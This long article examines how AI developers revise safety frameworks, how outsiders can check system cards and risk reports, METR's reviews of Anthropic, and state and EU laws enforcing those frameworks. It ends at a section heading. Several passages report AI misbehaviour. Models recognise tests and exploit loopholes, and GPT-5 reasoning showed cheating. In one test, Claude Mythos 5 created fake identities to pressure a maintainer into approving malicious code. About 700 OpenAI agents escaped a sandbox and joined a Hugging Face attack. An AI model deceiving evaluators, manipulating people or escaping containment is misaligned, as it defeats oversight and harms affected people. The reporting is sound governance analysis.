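Anthropic's main argument for version 3.0 is that if one company paused alone, the least careful companies would set the pace. It adds that a careful company would lose much of its ability to do safety research if it fell behind. Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models".

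The argument depends on what competitors would do. A pause might persuade other companies to slow down or governments to act, which would help. Anthropic acknowledges that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for. It therefore gave up the commitment before it had to choose between keeping it and falling behind.

The old policy already had an exception for that choice. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The exception in the second version was much broader. According to Williams and Freund, it let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic also said it would invest significantly in making the case for regulation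 to the US government.

A defender of version 3.0 can therefore say that the promise was always conditional. But the new version also changed what happens when Anthropic doesn't know how careful its competitors are:

| What Anthropic knows about competitors | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|
| All have strong safeguards | Anthropic must have the required safeguards or pause | Anthropic must match their overall protection, and delay if necessary |
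| One is passing a threshold without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic may lower its own | Anthropic follows its own, more modest plan |
| It can't tell | The strict requirements still apply | The more modest plan applies |

The last row matters most because Anthropic expects to often lack enough information about its competitors. Anthropic needed evidence about a competitor to relax its safeguards under version 2, but under version 3 it usually needs such evidence before it has to strengthen them.

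### Did Anthropic mislead people?

Critics also object to how Anthropic presented the promise. The policy's opening sentence contained the commitment not to train or deploy without adequate safeguards, while the exception was in a footnote. Williams and Freund conclude that Anthropic gave the impression that the pause was binding and failed to correct it. Some readers still argue that the commitment was stronger than Anthropic now suggests.

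This criticism is persuasive even if version 3.0 was the right decision. A promise to pause can reassure customers, attract staff and influence lawmakers long before the developer has to keep it. Anthropic had those advantages for more than two years. It may be right about competition and still have let people rely on a stronger commitment than it had made.

Williams and Freund nevertheless came to see the revision more favourably than they had at first. They compare three options for Anthropic. It could keep the promise and pause, but it would fall behind. It could keep the promise and use the exception to avoid pausing, which would give it a reason to understate the extra risk from its models. Or it could drop the promise, explain why and publish more about the risks. They prefer the last option, because they think it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep a commitment the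 company won't follow.

Anthropic had other choices. Williams and Freund suggest that it could have promised a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or board approval before releasing models above a certain level. Neither promise would have required it to stop while others continued. They also argue that a company worried about collective action should push harder for regulation. Anthropic's chief executive has since published proposals for AI legislation, alongside voluntary steps by the company, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

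Chris Painter, a director at METR, liked the emphasis on public risk reporting but worried about a "frog-boiling" effect. Without a fixed threshold at which it must stop, a company can justify each small increase in risk and end up accepting a level of risk it would once have refused.

Engadget also connects the revision to US Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth's demand for unrestricted military access to Claude, because news of both came out on the same day. The timing is weak evidence of a link. The dispute with Hegseth was about mass surveillance and weapons that fire without human involvement, which Anthropic restricts in its usage policies, not in the safety policy it revised.

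### Smaller edits after the rewrite

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026, and some of these changes made it stronger. Version 3.2 allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request outside reviews, and version 3.4 requires Anthropic to show where it has removed material from public risk reports. But version 3.4 also narrowed who must receive the full report, from everyone with regular clearance to at least 200 employees.

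The threshold for automated AI research shows how much a clarification can matter. In April 2026 Anthropic wrote on its website that the edits in version 3.1 didn't significantly change the policy's substance. In the changelog it said the same about the edits overall, but added a qualification missing from the website, that the new definition of this threshold involved "some substantive changes".

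In July Anthropic decided that the threshold isn't crossed when AI only keeps AI progress from slowing down, a case the earlier wording had left open. For example, progress might have slowed to half its normal speed without help from AI, but stayed at the normal speed with it. Progress would then be twice as fast as it would have been without AI, but no faster than before. Anthropic excluded this case because the threshold is meant to detect the start of a runaway acceleration.

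That is a sensible reading of the threshold's purpose. It also rules out one way Anthropic might have had to declare the threshold met. The new definition took effect a week before the date on which the August risk report assessed the company's models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on policy changes since the previous report, so readers could see that the definition had changed.

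### OpenAI's clause on competitors

OpenAI published the second version of its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025, a day before it released its o3 model. It had previously said it wouldn't release a model that presented more than a "medium risk", according to Fortune (2025). The new version removes the "low" and "medium" labels, which OpenAI said had played no practical role in its work. OpenAI can now release a model with High capability if its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

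The two versions are hard to compare because "medium" described a level of risk, while "High" describes what a model can do. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* finds the new structure more sensible and welcomes the attention to misaligned models inside the company. But it says the document "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI doesn't say how sure it must be that the safeguards work.

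Fortune reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI's policy is narrower than that. The company must first "rigorously" confirm the rival's release, and it must still meet conditions on overall risk, disclosure and staying more protective than the rival.

Still, the clause lets the least careful developer influence everyone else's minimum. Suppose OpenAI's safeguard blocks 95 percent of dangerous requests, and a rival releases a similar model with a safeguard that blocks 40 percent. If OpenAI's other conditions hold, it could in principle lower its requirement to 50 percent and still be more protective than the rival. The condition on overall risk should prevent such a large drop if OpenAI applies it strictly.

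OpenAI also wrote in April 2025 that it expected to revise the framework again before any of its models reached Critical capability. But when it classified Astra as Critical on 1 September 2026, it still linked to the April 2025 version. Two weeks earlier, it had announced a rewrite of the framework, which mostly dated back to 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

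The same framework has a firmer rule for this situation than the expected update, which isn't a promise. It requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in August the company paused only the Astra work that didn't meet its new security controls. OpenAI could argue that those controls were the required standard. A stricter reader could answer that it should have defined the standard first and stopped all of Astra's development until then. Readers of the next version can check whether the word "halt" has been kept or changed.

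### The Future of Life Institute's grades

In July 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against catastrophic AI risks, concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause if their systems approached specified danger thresholds. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*.

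The finding was part of the institute's AI Safety Index, for which seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six categories. The reviewers relied mostly on public policies, research, news reports and company disclosures, and the institute also sent the companies a survey.

| Company | Result in July 2026 | Answered the survey? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+, first place | Yes |
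| OpenAI | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | Yes |
| Meta | Fourth place, up from sixth | Yes |
| xAI | Failed, seventh place, down from fourth | No |
| DeepSeek | Failed | No |
| Mistral | Failed | No |
| Alibaba | Overall grade not reported by Axios | No |

None of the three companies with failing grades answered the survey. They may have weaker safety practices, but the reviewers also had less information about them. Mistral objected that the method penalises open models, whose users can add their own safety controls. The institute has long called for strong action on AI risk, and several reviewers share its concerns, so another panel might have graded less harshly.

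The grades are also a poor measure of whether a company has weakened its promises. Anthropic came first in the same report that criticised it for retreating from a promise to pause, because the index covers many other things. A company that never promised to pause can't weaken that promise, but this doesn't make it safer.

The finding that commitments were weakened is easier to check than the grades. Anthropic's two texts clearly support it. OpenAI's clause on competitors supports "weakened" but not "eliminated", since the 2025 framework still has the rule to halt development. Axios doesn't quote the old and new wording for Google DeepMind and Meta, so checking those cases requires comparing each company's old and new frameworks directly.

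### How to check a revision

An outsider can do most of this work with saved copies of the policy and a list of model releases.

1. Archive the policy before it changes. Save the full document, the web page that summarises it and any related list of goals, with the date. Anthropic's goals are in a separate roadmap, and Anthropic keeps the old wording of completed or significantly modified goals on another page. An independent copy is safer than relying on the company's archive. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to company policies, stores dated versions with a digital fingerprint for each. The Midas Project's Watchtower dashboard also tracks changes to safety policies.

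2. Compare the complete texts, including footnotes and definitions. Software can find the differences, but a person has to judge them. In July 2026 ConductAtlas flagged a change to OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework that only replaced a link to an article. Anthropic's exception for insiders was also a small edit, but it changed whom the company had to guard against. Then look for each important change in the company's summary and changelog. If it appears in neither, it is a silent deletion.

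3. Date the revision against model releases, test results and risk reports. A short gap doesn't prove that the company changed a rule to avoid breaking it, because companies often review their policies when a new model is nearly ready. It does show which decision to examine.

4. Ask whether the new rule would have allowed something that the old one forbade. Use a specific case instead of judging whether the text sounds stricter. In 2024, for example, Anthropic admitted that it had completed a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. The next version extended the interval to six months, so the same delay would no longer have been a violation.

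Applied to the main revisions, the last two steps give these results:

| Revision | Nearby event | What the new rule allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0, October 2024 | Tests finished three days late | Up to six months between tests instead of three |
| Anthropic 2.1, March 2025 | 52 days before Opus 4 | Reaching ASL-3 without fully defining ASL-4 |
| OpenAI version 2, April 2025 | One day before o3 | Weaker safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model with less protection |
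| Anthropic 2.2, May 2025 | Eight days before Opus 4 | Meeting ASL-3 without protection against sophisticated insiders |
| Anthropic 3.0, February 2026 | Two weeks after the decision on Opus 4.6 | Continuing without the strictest safeguards, even if no competitor had triggered the old exception |
| Anthropic 3.2, April 2026 | None identified | Nothing new for the company; the trust gained power |
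| Anthropic 3.4, July 2026 | One week before the risk report's assessment date | Withholding the full risk report from some staff with regular clearance |

The texts of the old and new rules can show that the new one is looser, but not whether the company complied with the old one until the change. To check that, an investigator would need a record from before the revision, such as a system card, an outside review or an employee's account, and would have to compare it with the version in force at the time.

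## What outsiders can check in Western safety reports

Outsiders can repeat some of the tests in a Western developer's safety report. But the most important claims about severe risks often concern unreleased models, security or internal data. To assess those claims, readers depend on the company and the few reviewers it lets in, and even the reviewers may be unable to publish their evidence. In November 2026, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

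### How to read a system card

Readers of a system card should note, for each result, which version of the model was tested, whether its filters were on, and who ran the test. If the questions are public and the model is on the market, anyone can rerun the test. If the developer keeps the questions secret, an outsider can only build a similar test and see whether the results roughly agree.

Bengio and colleagues warn that reliable testing before release has become harder, because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in them. An outsider who repeats a test exactly may get the same misleadingly good score, so it helps to add new questions that look like ordinary use.

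Some claims in a system card are about the developer's own work rather than the model's answers. In 2026, for example, Anthropic used its cards to report how much its own progress had sped up, which nobody can check by chatting with the model. The figure was at least 1.5 times in the card for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 times in one for a Haiku model, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

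Staff surveys are an even weaker basis for such claims, because people are poor at judging how much a tool speeds them up. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes the figure in its title and offers a low-confidence guess that AI sped up the employees' work about 1.55 times.

### Sorting the claims in Anthropic's August 2026 report

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is good for practising this kind of checking because its misalignment section sets out the argument as eight numbered claims. The table sorts several claims from the report by how far an outsider can check them.

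| Claim | Who can check it | What limits the check |
|---|---|---|
| The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | Anyone who can use the released models, in part | A model might hide what it can do |
| Alignment tests make severe hidden misalignment unlikely | Anyone who can use the released models, in part | A model might recognise the tests |
| The training process is somewhat unlikely to have caused such misalignment | A reviewer with access to training records | Users see only the finished model |
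| Safeguards are likely to prevent catastrophic harm from many kinds of internal use | A reviewer who can attack the internal systems | The public can't reach these systems |
| Research is faster thanks to AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2" | A reviewer with internal data | Public models give only a partial picture |
| Claude writes a "large majority" of the code Anthropic adds to its products | Nobody without access to the company's code records | The public depends on the company's word |
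| The model weights are secure | Nobody without access to the security systems | Publishing the details could help thieves |

Unreleased models are the hardest for outsiders to check. The report covers a "Model 2" that Anthropic doesn't plan to release and that appears to be stronger than its top Mythos model, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Outsiders can test a released model and hope that Model 2 behaves similarly, but Anthropic lists sudden changes as models grow among the limitations of its argument.

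Readers can check some of the reasoning without any access. Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that its models have severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects all their behaviour. It gives four arguments, based on its earlier models, its experiments with deliberately adversarial training, the way it trained the current models, and its alignment tests. Anthropic says each argument alone shows only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

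Four modest arguments can add up to a strong conclusion, but only if they are fairly independent. Suppose a reader starts with even odds of hidden misalignment, and each argument divides those odds by three. Four independent arguments reduce the odds to 1:81, a probability of about 1.2 percent. If all four would fail for the same reason, they count as one argument, and the probability is 25 percent. A model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test could cause this shared failure, at least among the arguments that depend on testing. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

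A company can also report honestly and still be wrong. Anthropic disclosed in the August report that one of its classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous content, had a gap that the company did not notice for eleven months. It then revised an earlier risk rating for chemical and biological weapons upward, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Readers of the previous report could not have known that its rating was too low.

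The August report also includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment. This review may catch mistakes, but it can't replace an outside review because Claude is Anthropic's product and one of the subjects of the assessment.

### Four levels of access

Even with only public access, researchers can run their own tests on a released model, and the Future of Life Institute's graders worked mostly from public documents. METR (2026) used its own set of tasks to measure the length of software tasks that various Claude models can handle. Such measurements can contradict a company's claims about a released model, but they don't cover models that only its staff can use.

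Evaluators or government institutes with early access can test a model before its release, as METR did with GPT-5 in 2025. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning found many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. OpenAI itself supplied some of the evidence, by answering an "assurance checklist" that made METR more confident that its results weren't misleading.

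Specialist testers can find behaviour that ordinary users might never see. Bot Mutiny reports that, in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure the real maintainer of a software project into approving malicious code. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

Some outside reviewers can read a company's unredacted report. Anthropic gave METR both the redacted and unredacted drafts of a pilot report on sabotage risk (METR, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025). METR (2026) also reviewed an unredacted version of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. A reviewer with both versions can say whether the redacted passages matter, but is still judging an argument that the company wrote.

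The misalignment section of the August report had a review of this kind. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied only on the internal version of the report and called their work "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

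A reviewer with access to internal data or systems can test the company's evidence directly. In March 2026 a METR staff member finished three weeks of attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR. Even careful reading would not have revealed them. METR and Redwood Research later ran a similar test at OpenAI. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected its working systems, but METR hasn't verified that.

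### When Anthropic has to allow an outside review

Anthropic's policy provides for an outside review of a risk report in three situations:

- The report covers a "highly capable" model, and Anthropic considers the public version significantly redacted. The reviewer must then also assess whether the redactions change the report's conclusions.
- Anthropic has met its threshold for automated research. On 2 November 2026 it said only that it might soon do so, but on 10 November it declared the threshold met. At least one outside expert should therefore review the report due by mid-February 2027.
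- The Long-Term Benefit Trust requests a review. It had not done so for the August report, according to Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

The threshold for "highly capable" is very high. Williams and Freund explain that such a model could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security. Anthropic decides whether a model meets that threshold and whether its own redactions are significant. METR's work that autumn therefore seems to have gone beyond what the policy required.

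Anthropic also decides what to redact. In an April 2026 update on Mythos Preview, it said it had removed text that could increase the risk of misuse or reveal commercially sensitive information. Both are legitimate reasons, but outsiders can't tell how strictly the company applies them. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic redacted an entire appendix, including the title, so readers didn't know its subject. The policy now requires Anthropic to mark where it has removed material, but readers still can't tell from a mark how important the missing text is.

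### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic is the most detailed of these reviews. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

METR called the access Anthropic gave it unprecedented. This access included measurements from model training, test scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. But *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. For much of the work, METR was therefore analysing data that Anthropic had collected.

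The main public evidence comes from an index that combines benchmark scores, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the index had risen since October 2025 with how fast it rose between March 2024 and October 2025:

| Basis for the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
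| Main calculation from the index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Alternative ways to analyse the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

According to METR, the lower figure across all developers may mean that Anthropic's earlier figures are too low, or that Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power hadn't caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of it. If progress became twice as fast and AI caused 80 percent of the increase, progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR also reported that AI couldn't yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training.

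These results mostly concern tasks with clear instructions and right answers. Anthropic's models are also close to the maximum score on many of its benchmarks, which makes further progress harder to measure. A faster rise in the index doesn't prove that the models are improving equally fast at messier work.

Outsiders with access only to public models would have had a weaker case that progress was accelerating. Mowshowitz explains that they could have argued that progress was steady except for a single jump when Mythos appeared. Including the unreleased models makes that interpretation hard to defend. An evaluator who tests only released models may therefore notice an acceleration late.

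### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's assessment. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's own findings depended on it. It used that right to publish a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss. The missing evidence includes key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

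Anthropic justifies the redactions by saying the information could speed up other developers. This is plausible, and their faster progress could increase the risk. But the redactions prevent outsiders from checking METR's central conclusion. Outsiders can examine the published index, but its range of 1.1 to 2.9 times could mean either a small acceleration or a dramatic one.

The missing evidence might not have settled the question either. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain. Mowshowitz wanted fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the report, and suggested that Congress ask for the full version. Government officials who read it in confidence could check METR's reasoning without revealing the evidence to competitors.

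Anthropic also limited what METR could investigate. Halfway through, it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between improving capabilities and working on safety. METR had reached no conclusion on this, so the public learned only that the check hadn't taken place.

### How the August report understated the acceleration

With access to the private August report, METR found a problem that no reader of the public version could have found. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI sped up research by less than a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low. But *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic added, "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

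METR calculated the factor of 1.97 from one leading indicator in the private report, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement may have been literally true, but it was also compatible with a factor of 1.2, so a reader could easily have thought that Anthropic was far from a threshold it had almost reached.

Anthropic expressed less certainty in its private report than in its public one, so this differs from an ordinary disagreement about evidence. An outside reviewer who can read both versions is in a good position to notice such a discrepancy. But the correction came almost three months after the report, and only because Anthropic had agreed to let METR see the private version.

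### The 2025 proposal for compliance reviews

METR mostly asks whether a company's argument about risk is convincing. A third-party compliance review asks whether the company did what its safety framework requires. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, propose ways to organise such reviews, from a basic check to a thorough investigation:

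| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | A Big Four accounting firm | A Big Four firm and an AI evaluation firm | A Big Four firm and subject experts |
| Evidence | Public documents and organisation charts | Internal reports and staff interviews as well | Day-to-day operations, monitoring systems and code as well |
| Published | The fact that a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
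| After a failure | No delay | Delay some actions until the company complies in a few key areas | Delay some actions until it complies in key areas |
| Timing | When the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

After a minimalist review, the public might learn only that it had happened. Outsiders can already read the framework and other public documents, so a review based on little else would add almost nothing to what they can check. A comprehensive review is much more useful because the reviewer could, for example, compare a promise to monitor AI agents with the monitoring system's records.

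Homewood and colleagues expect reviews to improve compliance as well as measure it. Employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit, and some tell reviewers about problems they haven't reported to management. A credible review could also reassure competitors, which matters because some frameworks allow weaker safeguards when a rival is careless.

Anthropic and G42 had already committed to compliance reviews when the proposal appeared. The outside reviews METR has published since then are not compliance reviews. They include assessments of Anthropic's risk reports and a pilot study of the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (METR, 2026) describes the pilot study. None of these reviews shows that a company followed its whole framework.

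### Are compliance reviews worth the trouble?

The most obvious drawback of an outside review is the time and money it takes. The company has to pay the reviewer, find documents, arrange interviews and have lawyers check what it shares. METR spent about 27 person-weeks on its work at Anthropic, not counting Anthropic's own staff time. That is little for a company of Anthropic's size, but it could be a serious burden for a small developer. Homewood and colleagues suggest a simpler review for companies that can't afford a full one, and a single contact person to save staff time.

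Leaks are a more serious concern, because reviewers might learn how a company protects its model weights, and a thief could use that information. Homewood and colleagues cite a case in which an Amazon Web Services insider found a weakness during a security review and later used it to reach sensitive data from the bank Capital One. They recommend tracking which files reviewers open, limiting each person's access and using secure reading rooms. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and uses codenames for unreleased models. These measures reduce the risk but can't remove it, so a company may still have good reason to keep some security details from reviewers.

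Reviewers may also avoid criticising a company they depend on. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the autumn assessment, but it used free access to Anthropic's models. It acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work.

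METR's record is some evidence that a reviewer can stay critical. In May 2026 it published criticism of Anthropic's February report, and three months later Anthropic gave it much deeper access. But Anthropic could have refused that access, and another company might. Reviewers would depend less on the companies if a regulator or an independent fund chose and paid them, although they would still need a company's cooperation unless a law required it.

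A passing result can also reassure people too much, because a company can fully comply with a weak framework. Anthropic, for example, can comply with its current policy without adopting the strictest safeguards. Homewood and colleagues distinguish compliance reviews from adequacy reviews, which assess whether the framework and its safeguards are good enough. Anyone publishing a result should state which kind of review it came from and what evidence the reviewer saw.

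### How little outside assessment exists

Since most risk management by AI developers is still voluntary, outside reviewers usually get access only if the company invites them. Bengio and colleagues warn that evidence on AI risks is slow to emerge and hard to assess. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, writes in a foreword to their report that risk management frameworks are "still immature", with few quantitative benchmarks and significant gaps in the evidence.

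Access is uneven even among the companies that have published frameworks. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as partners in its pilot risk assessments, but not the other seven of the twelve developers on its list of published frameworks. Unless another evaluator has looked inside those seven companies, outsiders can judge them only by their public models and their own documents.

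## When the law enforces a developer's own policy

In August 2025, xAI released a coding model that exceeded the company's own published limit on dishonest answers, and it faced no legal consequence. California has since made it illegal for a large developer to break its own safety framework, and New York and Illinois will do the same in January 2027. These states let a company set its own limits, but they require it to publish a framework and can penalise it for breaking that framework.

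The European Union also uses company frameworks but adds legal duties that the companies didn't write. The US federal government has no comparable law and has relied on consumer protection powers, voluntary agreements and export controls.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Its strictest rules apply to "large frontier developers", companies that train the most powerful models and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

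The main duties are in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, which lists ten topics that a framework must cover. They include how the company sets its capability thresholds, protects its model weights, responds to incidents and manages the risks of using its own models internally. The law doesn't set the thresholds or the required strength of safeguards. In its analysis of an earlier draft, the California State Assembly called this a "light-touch approach" that relies on transparency.

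The company must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new model. The report must summarise the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the involvement of outside evaluators. A system card can serve as the report. The company may redact trade secrets and security details, but it must explain the redactions as far as it safely can and keep the unredacted text for five years, so an investigator could ask for the missing passages later.

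Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, as published by Public.Law, a company can be penalized up to $1 million per violation for failing to publish a required document, making a false statement, not reporting an incident or not following its framework. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty. Lawmakers reduced the maximum from $10 million late in the process, according to a California Legislature bill analysis.

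California also keeps assessments of internal use confidential. Companies send summaries of them to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. The office also receives reports of critical safety incidents, and from 2027 the state will publish anonymised information about these incidents once a year, according to the law firm ZwillGen (2025).

### New York and Illinois

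New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Amendments signed in March 2026 lowered these maximums from $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

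The amendments also gave the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to write and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). This power could matter more than the fines, because the department might be able to specify what a framework has to contain, which California leaves mostly to the companies.

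Illinois governor JB Pritzker signed a similar law on 6 July 2026. It also takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, and requires companies to disclose their safety practices and report significant incidents. Its main addition is an annual audit. Developers must hire an independent third party to check their compliance, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

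The audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. The law sets requirements for the auditors' competence, their conflicts of interest and the publication of their reports, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). An auditor who can read internal records may find violations that a state attorney general would never hear about.

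### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act sets duties that apply whatever a company has promised. Article 55 requires the provider of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk", a category for the most capable models, to evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties took effect on 2 August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

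A Code of Practice from July 2025 describes one way to meet these duties. A company that signs it agrees to write a safety framework, follow it and send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model the code covers. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Signatories need to publish only summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only where this helps to assess or reduce the risks.

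Breaking a framework is a separate violation in California but not under the Act. Still, a company that ignores its own framework will find it harder to argue that it has met Article 55.

| | Start | Who enforces it | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | January 2026 | The attorney general | Frameworks, reasons for major changes, transparency reports |
| New York | January 2027 | The attorney general and the Department of Financial Services | Frameworks |
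| Illinois | January 2027, with audits from 2028 | The state | Safety practices and audit reports |
| European Union | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | The European Commission | Some summaries of frameworks and model reports |

For a developer with annual revenue of $30 billion, the maximum EU fine would be $900 million, while the maximum fine for one violation in California would be $1 million.

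### Can a company still lower its standard?

A developer can still weaken its framework under all of these laws. In California, a company that makes a "material modification" must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It doesn't have to get permission or give advance notice, and the section sets no standard for the justification. A company could apparently follow a weaker rule for several weeks before publishing it.

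California's law wouldn't have stopped Anthropic from dropping its commitment to pause, as it did in February 2026. Anthropic published the new policy and its reasons by the day the change took effect, which is faster than California requires. New York and Illinois modelled their laws largely on California's, so companies there will also be able to revise their policies.

In the EU, a company that has signed the code must send the AI Office its updated framework and an explanation of the changes within five business days of confirming the update. The company doesn't need approval either. But its duty to reduce systemic risks stays the same, so the Commission could conclude that the new framework is too weak. A Californian official who thought a new framework was too weak would have to find some other violation.

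### The complaints against OpenAI

The first prominent accusation under SB 53 was the Midas Project's complaint about OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. The California attorney general's office told Fortune (2026) that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but wouldn't confirm or deny an investigation. It doesn't appear to have announced any SB 53 case over the release since.

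That silence doesn't show who was right. The office may have investigated and found no violation, or it may have had more urgent cases. OpenAI's defence, that its framework was ambiguous, could be weaker in court than it was in public. SB 53's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith applies only to the ban on false statements, so a company that honestly misread its own framework could still be liable for not following it.

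The Midas Project made a second complaint in September. In its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, OpenAI said it would give each new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four areas: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI then published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI said it was confident that it complied with the law and pointed to the findings in its system cards.

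OpenAI may have assigned the tiers without publishing them. That would satisfy its promise to assign them, but SB 53 also requires a summary of the results of any catastrophic-risk assessment done under the framework. OpenAI could argue that its system cards already contain the important results under other headings. This argument is least convincing for loss of control, because OpenAI used the Preparedness Framework for those cards, and that framework does not assess that risk.

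Even if the Midas Project is right, the fine would be small. Three releases could cost OpenAI up to $3 million if each counts as one violation, or up to $12 million if every missing tier counts separately, for 12 violations in total. The penalty section doesn't specify how to count violations.

### The hack that nobody had to report

SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to tell the state about the Hugging Face attack, although about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part. At a hearing on 10 August 2026, a state official said the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the law covers a narrow set of incidents, such as those involving death or injury, and excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

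At the same hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. She chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, which oversees this area, but apparently could judge compliance no better than the public.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. That bill would also have required annual outside audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 too, but after the attack it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

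### California sues under older laws

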